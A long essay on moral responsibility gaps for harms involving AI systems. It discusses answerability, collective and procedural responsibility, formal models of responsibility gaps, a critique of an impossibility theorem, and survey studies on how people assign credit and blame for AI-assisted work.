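Kiener's model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck. It would be callous for the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the family an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. He borrows part of the argument from John Gardner, who held that a reason still applies after someone fails to do what it required. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver can no longer keep the child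 safe, so he should do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family.

AI puts more people in the driver's position. In another of Kiener's examples, Carol's software mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up the car. The car skids because Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres with poor grip. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must both answer for it, as must any testers, designers, regulators and consultants who contributed. The size of a person's contribution can affect how strong the obligation is and whom to ask first, but a person is either answerable or not.

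The more generally one describes people's obligations, the more people have to answer. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system has a general obligation to guard against the risks normally associated with it. A model company clearly has some duty to reduce errors that customers will rely on. It is less clear that it has a duty to guard specifically against missed clauses in contracts, when people also use its model to write poems and plan holidays.

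The larger difficulty is that many people can be answerable for a harm without being to blame enough to match it, as when several people's small lapses cost the client a fortune. Kiener replies that once people have a fair and workable way of holding one another answerable, it is unclear why they would also need blame, unless the answers reveal that someone was at fault. This is persuasive in the lorry driver's case but less so for the small lapses, because there the answers do reveal faults, and the client's complaint is that those faults are too small for the loss.

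### From many hands to one organisation

If the difficulty is the number of contributors, it may have little to do with AI. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap associated with new AI systems reduces to one of two older problems, depending on how one conceives of AI agency. Either it is a case of many hands, or people should stop looking for a responsible individual and accept that a collective can be responsible.

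This fits the contract case well. The model company, the vendor and the firm are all involved, so one can examine what each person did or ask whether each organisation should answer as a body. The case of a developer who trains an agent at home and releases it fits less well. If the agent does something the developer could not have foreseen, only one person is involved, apart from those who wrote the software tools and the training text, so the number of people does not explain any responsibility gap. Da Silva also notes that responsibility gaps may not coincide with the problem of many hands, since some classic gap cases involve only three people.

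Individuals still matter when the organisation is held responsible. Thompson accepts that organisations can face legal and financial sanctions, but points out that their members will bear many of the consequences and have to carry out any reforms. If only the organisation is responsible, everyone in it is equally to blame or equally excused, whatever they did. At the law firm, the partner who ignored warnings would be treated the same as the paralegal who gave them.

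### When each party points to another

Having many answerable people may not help the client much. The firm can say that the vendor's assistant missed the clause, the vendor can say that the model came from another company, and the model company can say that its terms tell users to check the output. All three statements may be true, but each leaves out the speaker's own part, as does the lorry driver's claim that the accident had nothing to do with him.

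Kiener sees a practical dilemma, because nobody has the means to hold everyone answerable and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. The second claim seems too strong, given his own view that some people have a stronger obligation to answer and that it can be right to approach them first. In the contract case, the firm is an obvious place to start because it took the client's money, chose the assistant, holds the records and can question the vendor more easily than the client can. The law can go further and let a claimant recover the whole loss from one of several wrongdoers.

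An inquiry may stop with the first party to accept responsibility. Thompson observes that political leaders who "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and that their gesture often cuts short the search for others who are responsible. A managing partner's apology could likewise end the inquiry before the client finds out what the vendor knew.

Asking narrower questions also helps. Thompson points out that it may be impossible to identify anyone who caused the environmental harm from a massive oil spill, but easier to find out who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill traced the spill's immediate causes to a series of identifiable mistakes. The commission on the September 2001 terrorist attacks, by contrast, deliberately avoided assigning individual blame. Thompson thinks this weakened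 its report, because reformers could not tell which jobs needed redesigning. The client's lawyers would likewise learn more by asking who decided not to test the assistant on attached schedules than by asking who caused the loss.

### The bystander effect

People often do less when others could act. Psychologists call this the bystander effect, and one explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person leaves the matter to the others. Thompson similarly says that people in organisations who share responsibility for a harm are less likely to recognise their own part in it.

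None of this shows that they owe less. If ten people watch a child drown in shallow water and each waits for someone else to wade in, the presence of the other nine explains each person's delay but doesn't excuse it. But if one of them has already reached the child, the child no longer needs the rest. Each person's duty therefore depends on whether somebody else is really dealing with the problem. In Parfit's first rescue mission, the person who leaves the platform knows that someone else will take their place. The paralegal had no such assurance, because the senior lawyer seldom dealt with individual suggestions.

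Feelings can also mislead in the other direction. Kaiserman mentions a therapeutic exercise in which people with strong guilt divide a pie chart among everyone responsible for a past event. The exercise may help someone who has taken on too much blame, but their relief is not evidence that responsibility divides into shares.

An organisation still has to plan for how people behave. Suppose a single careful reader catches 60% of bad clauses. Two equally careful readers, working independently, would miss only 16%. But if each reads less carefully because of the other and catches only 35%, together they will miss about 42%, slightly more than the 40% a single careful reader would miss. A partner who knows about this tendency and adds a second reviewer without changing anything else has done very little to protect the client.

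Thompson admits that his remedy creates more hands, but their responsibilities are more precisely defined. He would assign named people to monitor an organisation's structure and correct its defects, so that it is clear whom to blame if they neglect this work. The firm could apply the same idea to the review by having the paralegal read every attached schedule and the senior lawyer read the ten riskiest clauses without the assistant. Neither could then assume that the other had done the reading for them.

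## Decision procedures that leave no individual responsible

Giving the paralegal and the senior lawyer separate tasks settles who does what, but an organisation also needs a rule for combining several people's judgements into one decision. Some rules can produce a decision that everyone thought was wrong, and if it does harm, each of them can truthfully say they were against it.

### A decision that every member opposed

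*The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) describes a university committee that has to decide whether to invite a candidate to a job interview. The three members vote on whether she is a good researcher, whether she is a good teacher and whether she will do her administrative duties, but not on the invitation itself. The committee invites her if a majority says yes to all three questions.

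| | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Will do administration? | Invite her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Member A** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Member B** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Member C** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Committee** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each of the three members thinks the candidate fails a different test and so should not get an interview, but she passes every test by two votes to one. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

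A company could adopt an AI system in the same way. Suppose three partners at the law firm vote separately on whether the contract assistant is accurate, secure and easy to check. Each partner doubts it on a different point, so it passes each test by two votes to one and the firm buys it. When it misses the bad clause, all three can say they thought the firm should not buy it.

That defence is weaker than it sounds, because two of the three partners had vouched for the assistant's accuracy. One of them opposed the purchase because of security and the other because the output was hard to check, but neither objection excuses a careless judgement about accuracy. If the assistant is inaccurate, there is a responsibility gap only if both had good reasons for their mistake, or if their carelessness was too slight relative to the harm.

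### Holding the group responsible

Philip Pettit concludes from cases like this that a group can be responsible for a decision even if none of its members is. The committee reached its decision by its own procedure, and no member wanted that decision. In a passage that Duijf and Van De Putte quote, he warns that if people never hold groups responsible, nobody will answer for some actions for which someone clearly should. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) similarly argues that organised groups that qualify as moral agents can bear responsibility that does not reduce to their members' responsibility. On this view, the firm can be responsible for adopting the assistant even if no partner is.

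One objection to holding the firm responsible is that its members can avoid responsibility themselves. The partners who judged the assistant accurate could let the firm apologise and pay, and never have to explain their votes. Another objection is that innocent people bear the penalty. If the firm has 50 equal partners and pays the client $1 million, each loses $20,000, including the 47 who had no vote. A partner who voted that the assistant was accurate may have retired before the firm pays.

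The first objection works only if the firm's responsibility replaces that of its partners. List describes group responsibility as additional to individual responsibility, so the client can hold the firm responsible and still ask who tested the assistant. The second objection is stronger against punishment than against compensation. All 50 partners shared the money the assistant saved, so it is fair for them to share the loss, whether or not they were at fault. A fine meant to condemn the firm is harder to justify to the 47, and harder still to justify to junior staff who lose their jobs because of it.

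The case for holding a group responsible is strongest when the fault lies in its procedure. The firm could have required a final vote on the purchase as a whole, and the partners would have unanimously rejected it. Perhaps no single partner could have changed the rules, but the partners together could have, so it makes sense to demand that the firm change them.

A company can also agree in advance to accept liability for what its AI does. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's work, reports his view that regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the AI is designed to be moral or an agreement transfers liability for what it does. It argues that such agreements can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only by relying on group responsibility that has an independent justification. That seems right, because a company can promise to pay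 for its agent's mistakes, but whether it deserves blame depends on how it chose, tested and supervised the agent. The company's responsibility also doesn't make the agent itself responsible. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that companies and AI agents differ too much for one to be a model for the other.

### Could the members have voted differently?

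*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) calls conclusions like Pettit's "too quick". Under Braham and van Hees's own test, summarised in their later paper *Voids or Fragmentation*, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they were capable of responsible action, contributed causally to the outcome, and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. The alternative need not have guaranteed a different outcome.

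On this test, all three members of the hiring committee are responsible, because each could have voted no on every criterion. Pettit's gap appears only if it is unreasonable to expect people to vote against their own opinions. Braham and van Hees think strategic voting of this kind is reasonable.

It is less reasonable when the votes are supposed to be expert judgements. A partner who believes the assistant is secure should not certify that it is insecure just to block the purchase. The committee members share their opinions before the procedure produces a decision, so any of them could have taken the more honest course of pointing out that nobody wanted this result and asking for a direct vote. A member who noticed the pattern and kept quiet is partly to blame. If the rules did not allow such a request, the people who wrote them owe an explanation.

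Duijf and Van De Putte consider members who may vote however they like but do not know how the others will vote. A member is not responsible for a decision if no other vote would have been at least as good at preventing it however the others voted, and better in some cases. The hiring committee then leaves no responsibility gap over the invitation, because voting no on everything is always the best way to prevent the invitation.

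Other procedures do leave gaps. In another of their examples, three experts advise a government on a farming policy. They vote on whether it would cause significant inequality among farmers, whether it would produce a food surplus and whether society needs a surplus. The government adopts the policy if it would not cause significant inequality and the other two answers match. All three experts answer that the policy would not cause significant inequality and would produce a surplus, but that society does not need one. The government therefore rejects the policy.

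If the rejection was a mistake, it is hard to say how any expert should have voted to prevent it. An expert could have made their own answers match by denying that there would be a surplus. But that vote would have led to rejection if the other two had disagreed about the surplus and agreed that society needed one. The expert could instead have said that society needed a surplus, but that would also have led to rejection if the other two had disagreed about the need and agreed that there would be no surplus. Every alternative vote does worse in some case, so on this account no expert is responsible.

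Duijf and Van De Putte prove that such gaps cannot arise when each criterion always counts in the same direction. In the farming case, a surplus counts for the policy if society needs one and against it otherwise. The criteria in a checklist for deploying AI usually count in only one direction, since greater accuracy or better security is never a reason against deployment. Companies that use such checklists will therefore find it hard to blame the voting procedure for a responsibility gap.

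### Gaps and diffusion between two officials

The computer scientists Jiang and Naumov (2025) define responsibility gaps more strictly in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. They call a person counterfactually responsible for a bad outcome if it happened and the person could have acted in a way that would have prevented it whatever the others did. A gap occurs when the outcome happens and nobody is counterfactually responsible for it, and diffusion occurs when two or more people are.

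Suppose a benefits agency's AI system wrongly stops a disabled man's payments. Two officials review the decision separately, and both let it stand. Who is counterfactually responsible depends on the agency's rule for reversing decisions.

| Rule | Who could have guaranteed a reversal? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both officials must agree to reverse the decision | Neither | Gap |
| Either official can veto the decision alone | Both | Diffusion |
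| One official has the final say and the other only advises | The official with the final say | Neither a gap nor diffusion |

The first rule resembles the procedure for clemency in many American states, where a prisoner receives clemency only if a board and then the governor support it. If the board supports clemency and the governor refuses, the governor alone is responsible for the execution. But if the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it, and the board could not have guaranteed clemency because the governor might have refused. On Jiang and Naumov's definition, nobody is then responsible for the execution, even if the prisoner was innocent.

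This is a strange verdict on the board, whose refusal made the execution certain. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge another notion of responsibility, on which people are responsible for what their actions guarantee. The gap also disappears on Braham and van Hees's test. If the governor would have agreed nine times out of ten, the board's refusal cut the prisoner's chance of being spared from 90% to zero. An official at the benefits agency who refuses to correct an obvious error should not escape blame because a colleague might also have refused.

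The second rule protects the man better than the first, because one careful official is enough to restore his payments. Jiang and Naumov consider diffusion undesirable because people may blame one another or leave the matter to someone else. But each official can be fully responsible, as can each of the two people who push a car into a lake. An agency should not give up a useful second veto just so that it has only one person to blame.

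In a second paper, *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) consider people who are responsible for the fact that no one is responsible. For example, if a conference fails to review a paper, the assigned reviewer is responsible. If nobody was assigned, there is a gap, and the committee's chair is responsible for it. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. If the chair fell ill and nobody took over, there is a second-order gap too.

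They prove that when people act in turn, once each, somebody is always responsible at some level, and that the number of levels needed never exceeds the number of people. Higher-order responsibility fits a manager who never assigned anyone to check an AI system's decisions, though it fits the clemency board less well. The board has second-order responsibility because, by supporting clemency, it could have ensured that the governor would be responsible for any execution. But the obvious complaint against the board is that it refused to spare an innocent person, not that it failed to make someone else responsible.

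### The order of decisions

Changing the order in which people act can remove a responsibility gap. In Jiang and Naumov's example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition that requires each team to include a woman and a man in the same colour costume. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume. They forget to coordinate, arrive in three different colours and are disqualified. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so there is a responsibility gap.

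If they choose in turn and can see the earlier choices, the result depends on the order:

- **Ann, Bob, Charles:** Bob and Charles can each match Ann. If neither does, both are responsible, so there is diffusion.
- **Bob, Ann, Charles:** Ann can match Bob, and Charles can match Ann. If neither does, there is diffusion again.
- **Bob, Charles, Ann:** Neither man can guarantee a match, since both are men and Ann has yet to choose. Ann can match either of them, so if the team is disqualified, she alone is responsible.

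The last order works because Ann in effect has the final say. She can save the team by matching one of the men or have it disqualified by wearing a colour that neither has chosen.

Having people act in turn cannot remove every gap, as the clemency case shows. It also cannot remove diffusion of responsibility that exists when they act simultaneously, because anyone who could be sure of preventing the outcome when acting simultaneously can still do so when acting in turn.

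In the hiring committee example, who is responsible depends on the definition of responsibility and the order of voting. If the members vote at the same time, none can guarantee that the committee will reject the candidate, because the other two might vote yes on everything. No one is therefore responsible under Jiang and Naumov's definition, whereas Braham and van Hees find all three members responsible. If A votes first and says the candidate is a poor researcher, B can guarantee a rejection by agreeing. If B disagrees, C can still guarantee a rejection by agreeing with A. B and C are then both responsible for the invitation under Jiang and Naumov's definition, although they cast the same votes as when everyone voted at once.

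This suggests that an organisation overseeing AI should let the last reviewer see what the earlier ones found. A senior lawyer can act on a paralegal's notes about a contract, but not if the two review it separately. If the last reviewer lacks the time or information to use the final say, however, the arrangement only makes it easier to decide whom to blame.

### What the definition leaves out

Jiang and Naumov assume that people who act later know what others have already done, but under their definition someone can be responsible without having been able to know what would result. If the software hides the evidence that the man qualifies for benefits, the official with the final say is still counterfactually responsible for leaving the decision in place. Most philosophers would excuse an official who had no reason to suspect an error. A rule can therefore be free of gaps in the formal sense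 even when nobody deserves blame for the outcome.

Their opening example shows the problem even more clearly. One author's uncle braked at a yellow light, but the lorry behind him could not stop, and the collision broke the uncle's neck. On their definition, the uncle is responsible because he could have avoided the collision by driving on. The lorry driver is not responsible, because once the uncle had braked, neither braking nor driving on would have prevented it.

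Jiang and Naumov add that the uncle was a nuclear physicist and must have known about the lorry's inertia, but the definition would give the same result if he had never looked in the mirror. The model also leaves out why the lorry could not stop. Its driver may have been following too closely, and that choice came before the two choices the model includes. A model of an official approving an AI system's decision can mislead in the same way if it starts when the decision appears on the screen and leaves out the manager who gave the official 30 seconds to check it.

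### Dictators and complexity

The third rule for the benefits agency avoids gaps and diffusion by giving one official all the power. Braham and van Hees prove a related result about fragmentation, which occurs when people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, a department chooses among Alice and Ben, who both work on social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the choice of a social choice theorist, the member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the choice of a man, and only the chair is responsible for both.

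Their theorem applies to decisions with at least three possible outcomes. If a procedure never leaves a gap and never fragments responsibility, it must have a dictator, someone who can force any outcome regardless of what others do. An organisation that wants to share power therefore has to accept that some combinations of choices will produce either a gap or fragmentation.

Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation. They worry that it makes people's responsibility harder to compare and can be unfair to people who had equal influence, but they think it is often harmless because it reflects different roles. This is usually true of AI oversight. A partner should answer for choosing the contract assistant and a paralegal for how they read the contract, so it would be odd to hold both responsible for exactly the same things.

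Jiang and Naumov study how hard it is to check a procedure for gaps and diffusion. A small table is enough for the benefits agency. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no decision, so 30 participants produce more than a billion. A formula can describe such a procedure compactly, but Jiang and Naumov prove that, on standard assumptions in computer science, no method can check every such formula efficiently.

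Ruling out gaps is harder than ruling out diffusion. For every way the harm could happen, one has to find a person who could have prevented it whatever the others did next. This problem is Π₃-complete, while ruling out diffusion is Π₂-complete. Surprisingly, checking that a procedure has neither gaps nor diffusion is no harder than checking for diffusion alone. These results matter little to a firm with three reviewers, but they make a general, fast test unlikely for large networks of people and AI agents.

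### The Accountability Horizon

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) presents a theorem that if sufficiently autonomous AI agents work in a feedback loop with people, there is no acceptable way to divide responsibility among individuals. In such a loop, each member's output affects what the others do next. For example, an AI contract assistant might adjust to a paralegal's corrections while the paralegal adjusts to its suggestions.

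They require any acceptable division to satisfy four axioms:

1. *Attributability*: only those whose actions affected the outcome can have a share of the responsibility.
2. *Foreseeability*: nobody's share can exceed the probability of the outcome given what they did and knew.
3. *Non-vacuity*: at least one share must reach some minimum size.
4. *Completeness*: the shares must add up to one.

Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two scores between 0 and 1. One reflects how often the agent acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve, and the other reflects how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent that scores 0.875 and 0.8 has an autonomy of 0.7. If a loop contains several AI agents, they use the lowest autonomy value.

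They argue that members of the loop cannot predict the independent part of what the AI does, so none can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − a, where a is the autonomy. The second axiom limits each member's share of responsibility to the same value, so the shares of n members add up to at most n(1 − a). The fourth axiom requires them to add up to one, which is impossible if a is greater than 1 − 1/n.

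In a loop with two members, the autonomy threshold is 0.5. If the AI's autonomy is 0.7, neither member can bear more than 0.3 of the responsibility, so at most 0.6 can be assigned and at least 0.4 is left over. The threshold rises to about 0.67 for three members and 0.9 for ten. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that more transparency or auditing cannot solve the problem unless it makes the AI less autonomous.

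They give a hypothetical trading system whose smallest loop has three members and whose autonomy is 0.621, just below the threshold. Raising the autonomy to 0.7 leaves a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. They also simulated 3,000 random systems, all of which behaved as the theorem predicts. But they calculated the unassigned share with the theorem's own formula, so this result was almost guaranteed. They acknowledge that the experiments test only whether the model is internally consistent.

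### Where the theorem fails

The fourth axiom repeats the pie fallacy of treating responsibility as a fixed total to divide. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider requiring a smaller total, but this only moves the threshold.

The second axiom is even less plausible. Suppose someone loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and fires. The chance of killing the stranger is one in six, so the axiom would limit the shooter's responsibility for the death to about 17%. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the limit with the principle that "ought implies can", but the shooter could easily have avoided firing. A small chance of harm may make a risk reasonable to take, but if the risk is still unreasonable, the small chance does not limit the blame for taking it.

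The proof also wrongly infers a low probability from low mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that a loop member's information reveals little about what a highly autonomous AI will do, and conclude that the member can give the outcome only a low probability. But a visitor to the Sahara who has not seen a forecast can still be almost certain that it will not rain tomorrow.

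Their appendix correctly states that the probability a person can give an outcome is at most the outcome's overall probability plus a term that depends on the mutual information. If the person's information reveals nothing, the second term is zero, but the overall probability remains. The appendix then states that combining this with the model of the AI gives the limit of 1 minus the autonomy, without explaining why the overall probability is no longer included. The longer proof for loops makes a similar mistake by assuming that a person cannot correctly predict any part of the AI's behaviour they have no information about.

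The contract assistant is a counterexample to the theorem. Suppose the assistant and the paralegal form a loop of two with an autonomy of 0.7, only they affect the result, and together they miss a bad clause in one contract out of 200. Over 1,000 contracts, the chance of missing at least one is about 99.3%. Both can foresee this, so each could bear half the responsibility without breaking the second axiom, and the shares would add up to one. If each could also have made the outcome slightly less likely, all four axioms hold in a case where the theorem implies they cannot.

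For one contract, the chance of a missed clause is only 0.5%, so the second axiom limits the two shares to a total of 1%, even if the AI has hardly any autonomy. But Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold. Their argument assumes that the limits on the shares add up to at least 100%, which is false for rare harms.

The same system can thus satisfy the axioms for a year's work and violate them for a single contract, with no change in its autonomy, because the probability of the outcome differs. One could repair the theorem by saying that if people's responsibility cannot exceed the probability of harm, they cannot be fully responsible for unlikely harms. But that is a reason to reject the second axiom, not evidence that autonomous AI creates responsibility gaps.

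Even if the proof were correct, the theorem would be a poor guide to whether people are responsible, because it allows machines to hold shares of responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga class as acceptable a hospital system in which one physician works in a loop with two AI agents, the lower of whose autonomy scores is 0.175. By their formula, the physician holds at most 0.825 of the responsibility for an outcome that only the loop can affect, so the AI agents must hold the rest. Anyone who thinks machines cannot be responsible would say that no one holds the agents' share.

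The theorem also leaves out the people who set up the loop. It concerns outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect. According to the appendix, every loop of people and AI has such outcomes, because an outsider's action does not change the rules by which the members respond. But outsiders can change what the members respond to. A partner outside the loop who gives the paralegal half an hour instead of two hours affects which clauses the paralegal finds, and may be the person most to blame.

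Tibebu and Shemtaga advise organisations to avoid small feedback loops, for instance by preventing AI agents from adapting to their reviewers' responses while a decision is in progress. This may make it easier to reconstruct what happened. But they say that one-way arrangements, in which people review the AI's output and the AI does not react to them, are acceptable at any level of autonomy. The lender's reviewer who has to check three hundred proposals a day could be in that position. Under the theorem, this would not be a problem, although the reviewer cannot properly check most of the proposals.

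## Taking ownership of work an AI produced

Even if no rule or theory makes anyone responsible for what an AI system did, someone can offer to take responsibility for it. After the missed clause, the law firm's managing partner might tell the client, "I take full responsibility." If the partner was careless, this admits a responsibility the partner already had, but if not, it is unclear whether the words change anything. Saying "I promise" creates a new duty, and some philosophers think accepting responsibility can do the same.

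### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior commander could write a "blank check" for autonomous weapons, accepting blame and punishment in advance for whatever the weapons did. The commander would agree to this as a condition of taking the post, and nobody would need to show any other link between the commander and a particular killing. They compared it to medical consent, in which a patient accepts the known risks of an operation and gives up the right to complain if one of them occurs.

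Kiener rejects the proposal because blame requires fault. A commander who was at fault deserves blame even without a declaration, and a declaration cannot make a faultless commander deserve it, just as nobody becomes worthy of hatred by claiming to be. Likewise, a partner who agrees in writing to take the blame for everything the contract assistant misses deserves that blame only if the partner was at fault. The agreement might still be useful because it gives the partner a strong reason to test the assistant. A partner who signed it and tested nothing would deserve blame for failing to test, not because of the agreement.

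### Making oneself answerable

However, Kiener (2025) thinks people can make themselves answerable even after the harm has happened. Kiener calls this a normative power, like the power to create a duty by promising or to give permission by consenting.

Kiener borrows from the philosopher David Owens, who holds that promises matter because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. Kiener argues that victims have a similar interest. They want someone to owe them an explanation, and they want to decide whether to insist on it. If the firm explains the missed clause only as a courtesy, the client has no right to ask anything further, but if a partner accepts that the client is entitled to an explanation, the client can ask more questions and complain if nobody replies.

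Kiener restricts the power to take responsibility to people who took part in developing or using the system, because a stranger who claimed responsibility would have nothing to explain and might seem to be mocking the victim. He admits that people may choose not to use this power, which would leave the gap open, but he thinks they sometimes have a duty to use it, such as when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully do so. Organisations can also make answerability a condition of certain jobs. This is easier to justify than requiring someone to accept whatever blame arises, because it commits the person only to explaining, apologising and following up.

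### The lorry driver

Bernard Williams used the example of a lorry driver who blamelessly kills a child to illustrate what he called agent-regret. A bystander may be just as sad about the death, but the driver also wishes his own action had not contributed to it. People sympathise with the driver partly because they recognise that he has a special relation to the death even though he is blameless.

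On Kiener's account of strict moral answerability, the driver must answer for the death even though he was careful, but his answer can be short and need not explain the brakes in technical detail. He might say that he did his best, that it was not enough, and that he could not have prevented what happened. If he refused to say anything, he would add what Kiener calls an expressive harm by treating the family's loss as no concern of his.

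The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver's judgement was sound. One could add that silence would be callous in anyone, including a passenger in the lorry. But the family would ask the driver, not the passenger, why the lorry was on that road and how fast it was going, and he could not reasonably reply that it was none of their business. This supports Kiener, at least about who owes an explanation.

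Strict answerability differs from strict liability, under which a person may have to pay or face punishment however careful they were. Evidence that the driver took care protects him from blame, and it is also most of what he has to tell the family. Baum and colleagues extend strict answerability to people who oversee AI agents, arguing that these people had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

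If Kiener is right about the driver, anyone who contributed to a harm and had a duty to guard against it is already answerable, so few people will need to volunteer to take responsibility. That leaves people such as the technician who installed the contract assistant on the paralegal's computer, who contributed but had no duty to check contracts. Volunteering is more useful when too many people are answerable. A client dealing with a firm, a vendor and a model company may get no reply from any of them, and a partner who volunteers gives the client somebody to question.

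### Moral entanglement

Goetze (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in *Mind the Gap: Autonomous Systems, the Responsibility Gap, and Moral Entanglement*, starting from the responsibility people take for what others do. In one example, a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do it, but people expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

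Goetze calls the parents morally entangled with the child's behaviour, because it is unclear where their agency ends and the child's begins. Developers are entangled with an AI system in the same way. They choose its training data, set its goals and decide when training is complete, and those who deploy it determine what inputs it receives. Even if nobody is to blame for a particular harm, these people have reason to do much of what a guilty person would have to do, such as apologising, helping the victim and explaining what happened.

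One of Goetze's examples shows why this might matter even when nobody has broken the law. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier, was leading a sniper team in Afghanistan when a small girl scouting for Taliban fighters spotted them. The law of war would have allowed the team to shoot her, but nobody suggested it, and Scharre thinks it would have been wrong. If an autonomous drone had killed her lawfully, there would have been no case for a court to try. Her family might have been able to ask only for an account from the people who built and deployed the drone.

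Goetze's account is weakest in how it measures the strength of an entanglement. Goetze holds that an entanglement is stronger, and more likely to create a real obligation, when the connection is central to the person's identity. A paralegal who loves the law would therefore owe the client more than a partner who cares mainly about sailing, even though the partner chose the AI assistant and kept the savings. Influence over the system would be a better measure.

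Goetze also counts the lorry driver as entangled, in his case with his own past self, because the driver will wonder what he might have done differently. This is strained, because in the example he could not reasonably have done anything differently, yet he still owes the family an answer. Kiener's account fits the driver better than Goetze's, which is better suited to parents, who did not cause the harm themselves.

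### An order to sign

In a hypothetical case, a claims handler at an insurance company has to sign letters that an AI system writes. The sentence "I have reviewed this decision and take full responsibility for it" appears above her signature. She has two minutes for each letter, the software has no button for rejecting one, and her manager has told her to sign or leave. In one of the letters, the insurer wrongly refuses to pay for an operation.

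She can refuse neither the responsibility nor the letter. Kiener models taking responsibility on promising, and a promise made under threat does not normally bind anyone, so her signature creates no new obligation. If she had freely agreed to answer for the letters when she took the job, she would owe the patient a reply, but she could say very little about a decision she neither made nor could stop. If she had the power to reject letters and the time to read them, she would be answerable with or without the declaration.

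Strict answerability gives a less certain result. Her signature helped cause the harm, and on Kiener's view it does not matter that a colleague would have signed instead. But it is doubtful that she had a duty to guard against wrong decisions, since she had no means of doing so. An employer should not be able to create that duty just by writing it into her job description. Baum and colleagues avoid this problem by referring to an opportunity to take precautions, because that opportunity belonged to the manager who designed the process. On Goetze's account, she is entangled with her employer's conduct, but probably only weakly. She has a reason to tell the patient she is sorry, though the patient could hardly demand it.

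She could also tell the patient truthfully that she had two minutes and no way to refuse. That would be a good answer, but it would damage the insurer. If the company forbids her to give it, the declaration exists to attract complaints, not to explain anything.

The patient may still be dissatisfied, since an explanation does not pay for an operation. Kiener accepts that his proposal can close a gap in answerability without closing one in blame or liability. But an honest explanation can reveal that somebody does deserve blame, such as the manager who set the two-minute limit.

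Employees may be too willing to accept responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants. Participants read about two teammates who made a harmful mistake while processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants, with no indication of which teammate was at fault. They gave the human employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. They did so even when they imagined being that employee. In one study, they rated their own responsibility at 55.6 with an AI teammate and 45.3 with a human one.

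The explanation that best fitted the data was that participants thought the AI had less autonomy. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, and participants only imagined making a mistake, which is easier than owning up to a real one. The result is also not clearly a bias. At most banks the human would be in charge of the software, so participants may have been making a sensible guess about the job. But the claims handler is not in charge, and onlookers may not make allowances for that. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a case in which a human merely carried out an AI's instructions, and they gave the human an average blame rating of 86.5 and the AI 57.2.

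### Less credit and the same blame

Owning AI output also means claiming the credit when it is good. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue that carelessness is enough for blame, but credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice. A student who submits an essay written by ChatGPT deserves little credit if it is excellent, but full blame if it libels someone.

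The asymmetry is not new, since a lazy writer without AI is in much the same position. But lazy writers used to produce mostly bad work, and with AI they often produce good work that earns them little credit. The argument also applies much less to someone who checks the output thoroughly. A lawyer who verifies every citation in an AI-written brief has made an effort and deserves credit for the checking, even if not for the prose.

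In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore in 2023. Participants read about Robin, who produced a blog post, skimmed it and put it online. In different versions, the post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation, and Robin had written it unaided, with a standard language model or with a personalised model trained on Robin's earlier writing. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. The table gives the change in points compared with writing unaided.

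| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5 | −4.2 (not significant) | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 (not significant) | +5.5 (not significant) | +2.7 (not significant) |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 (not significant) | −3.1 (not significant) | +2.2 (not significant) |

Participants in Singapore gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one. A programming error spoiled the unaided condition there.

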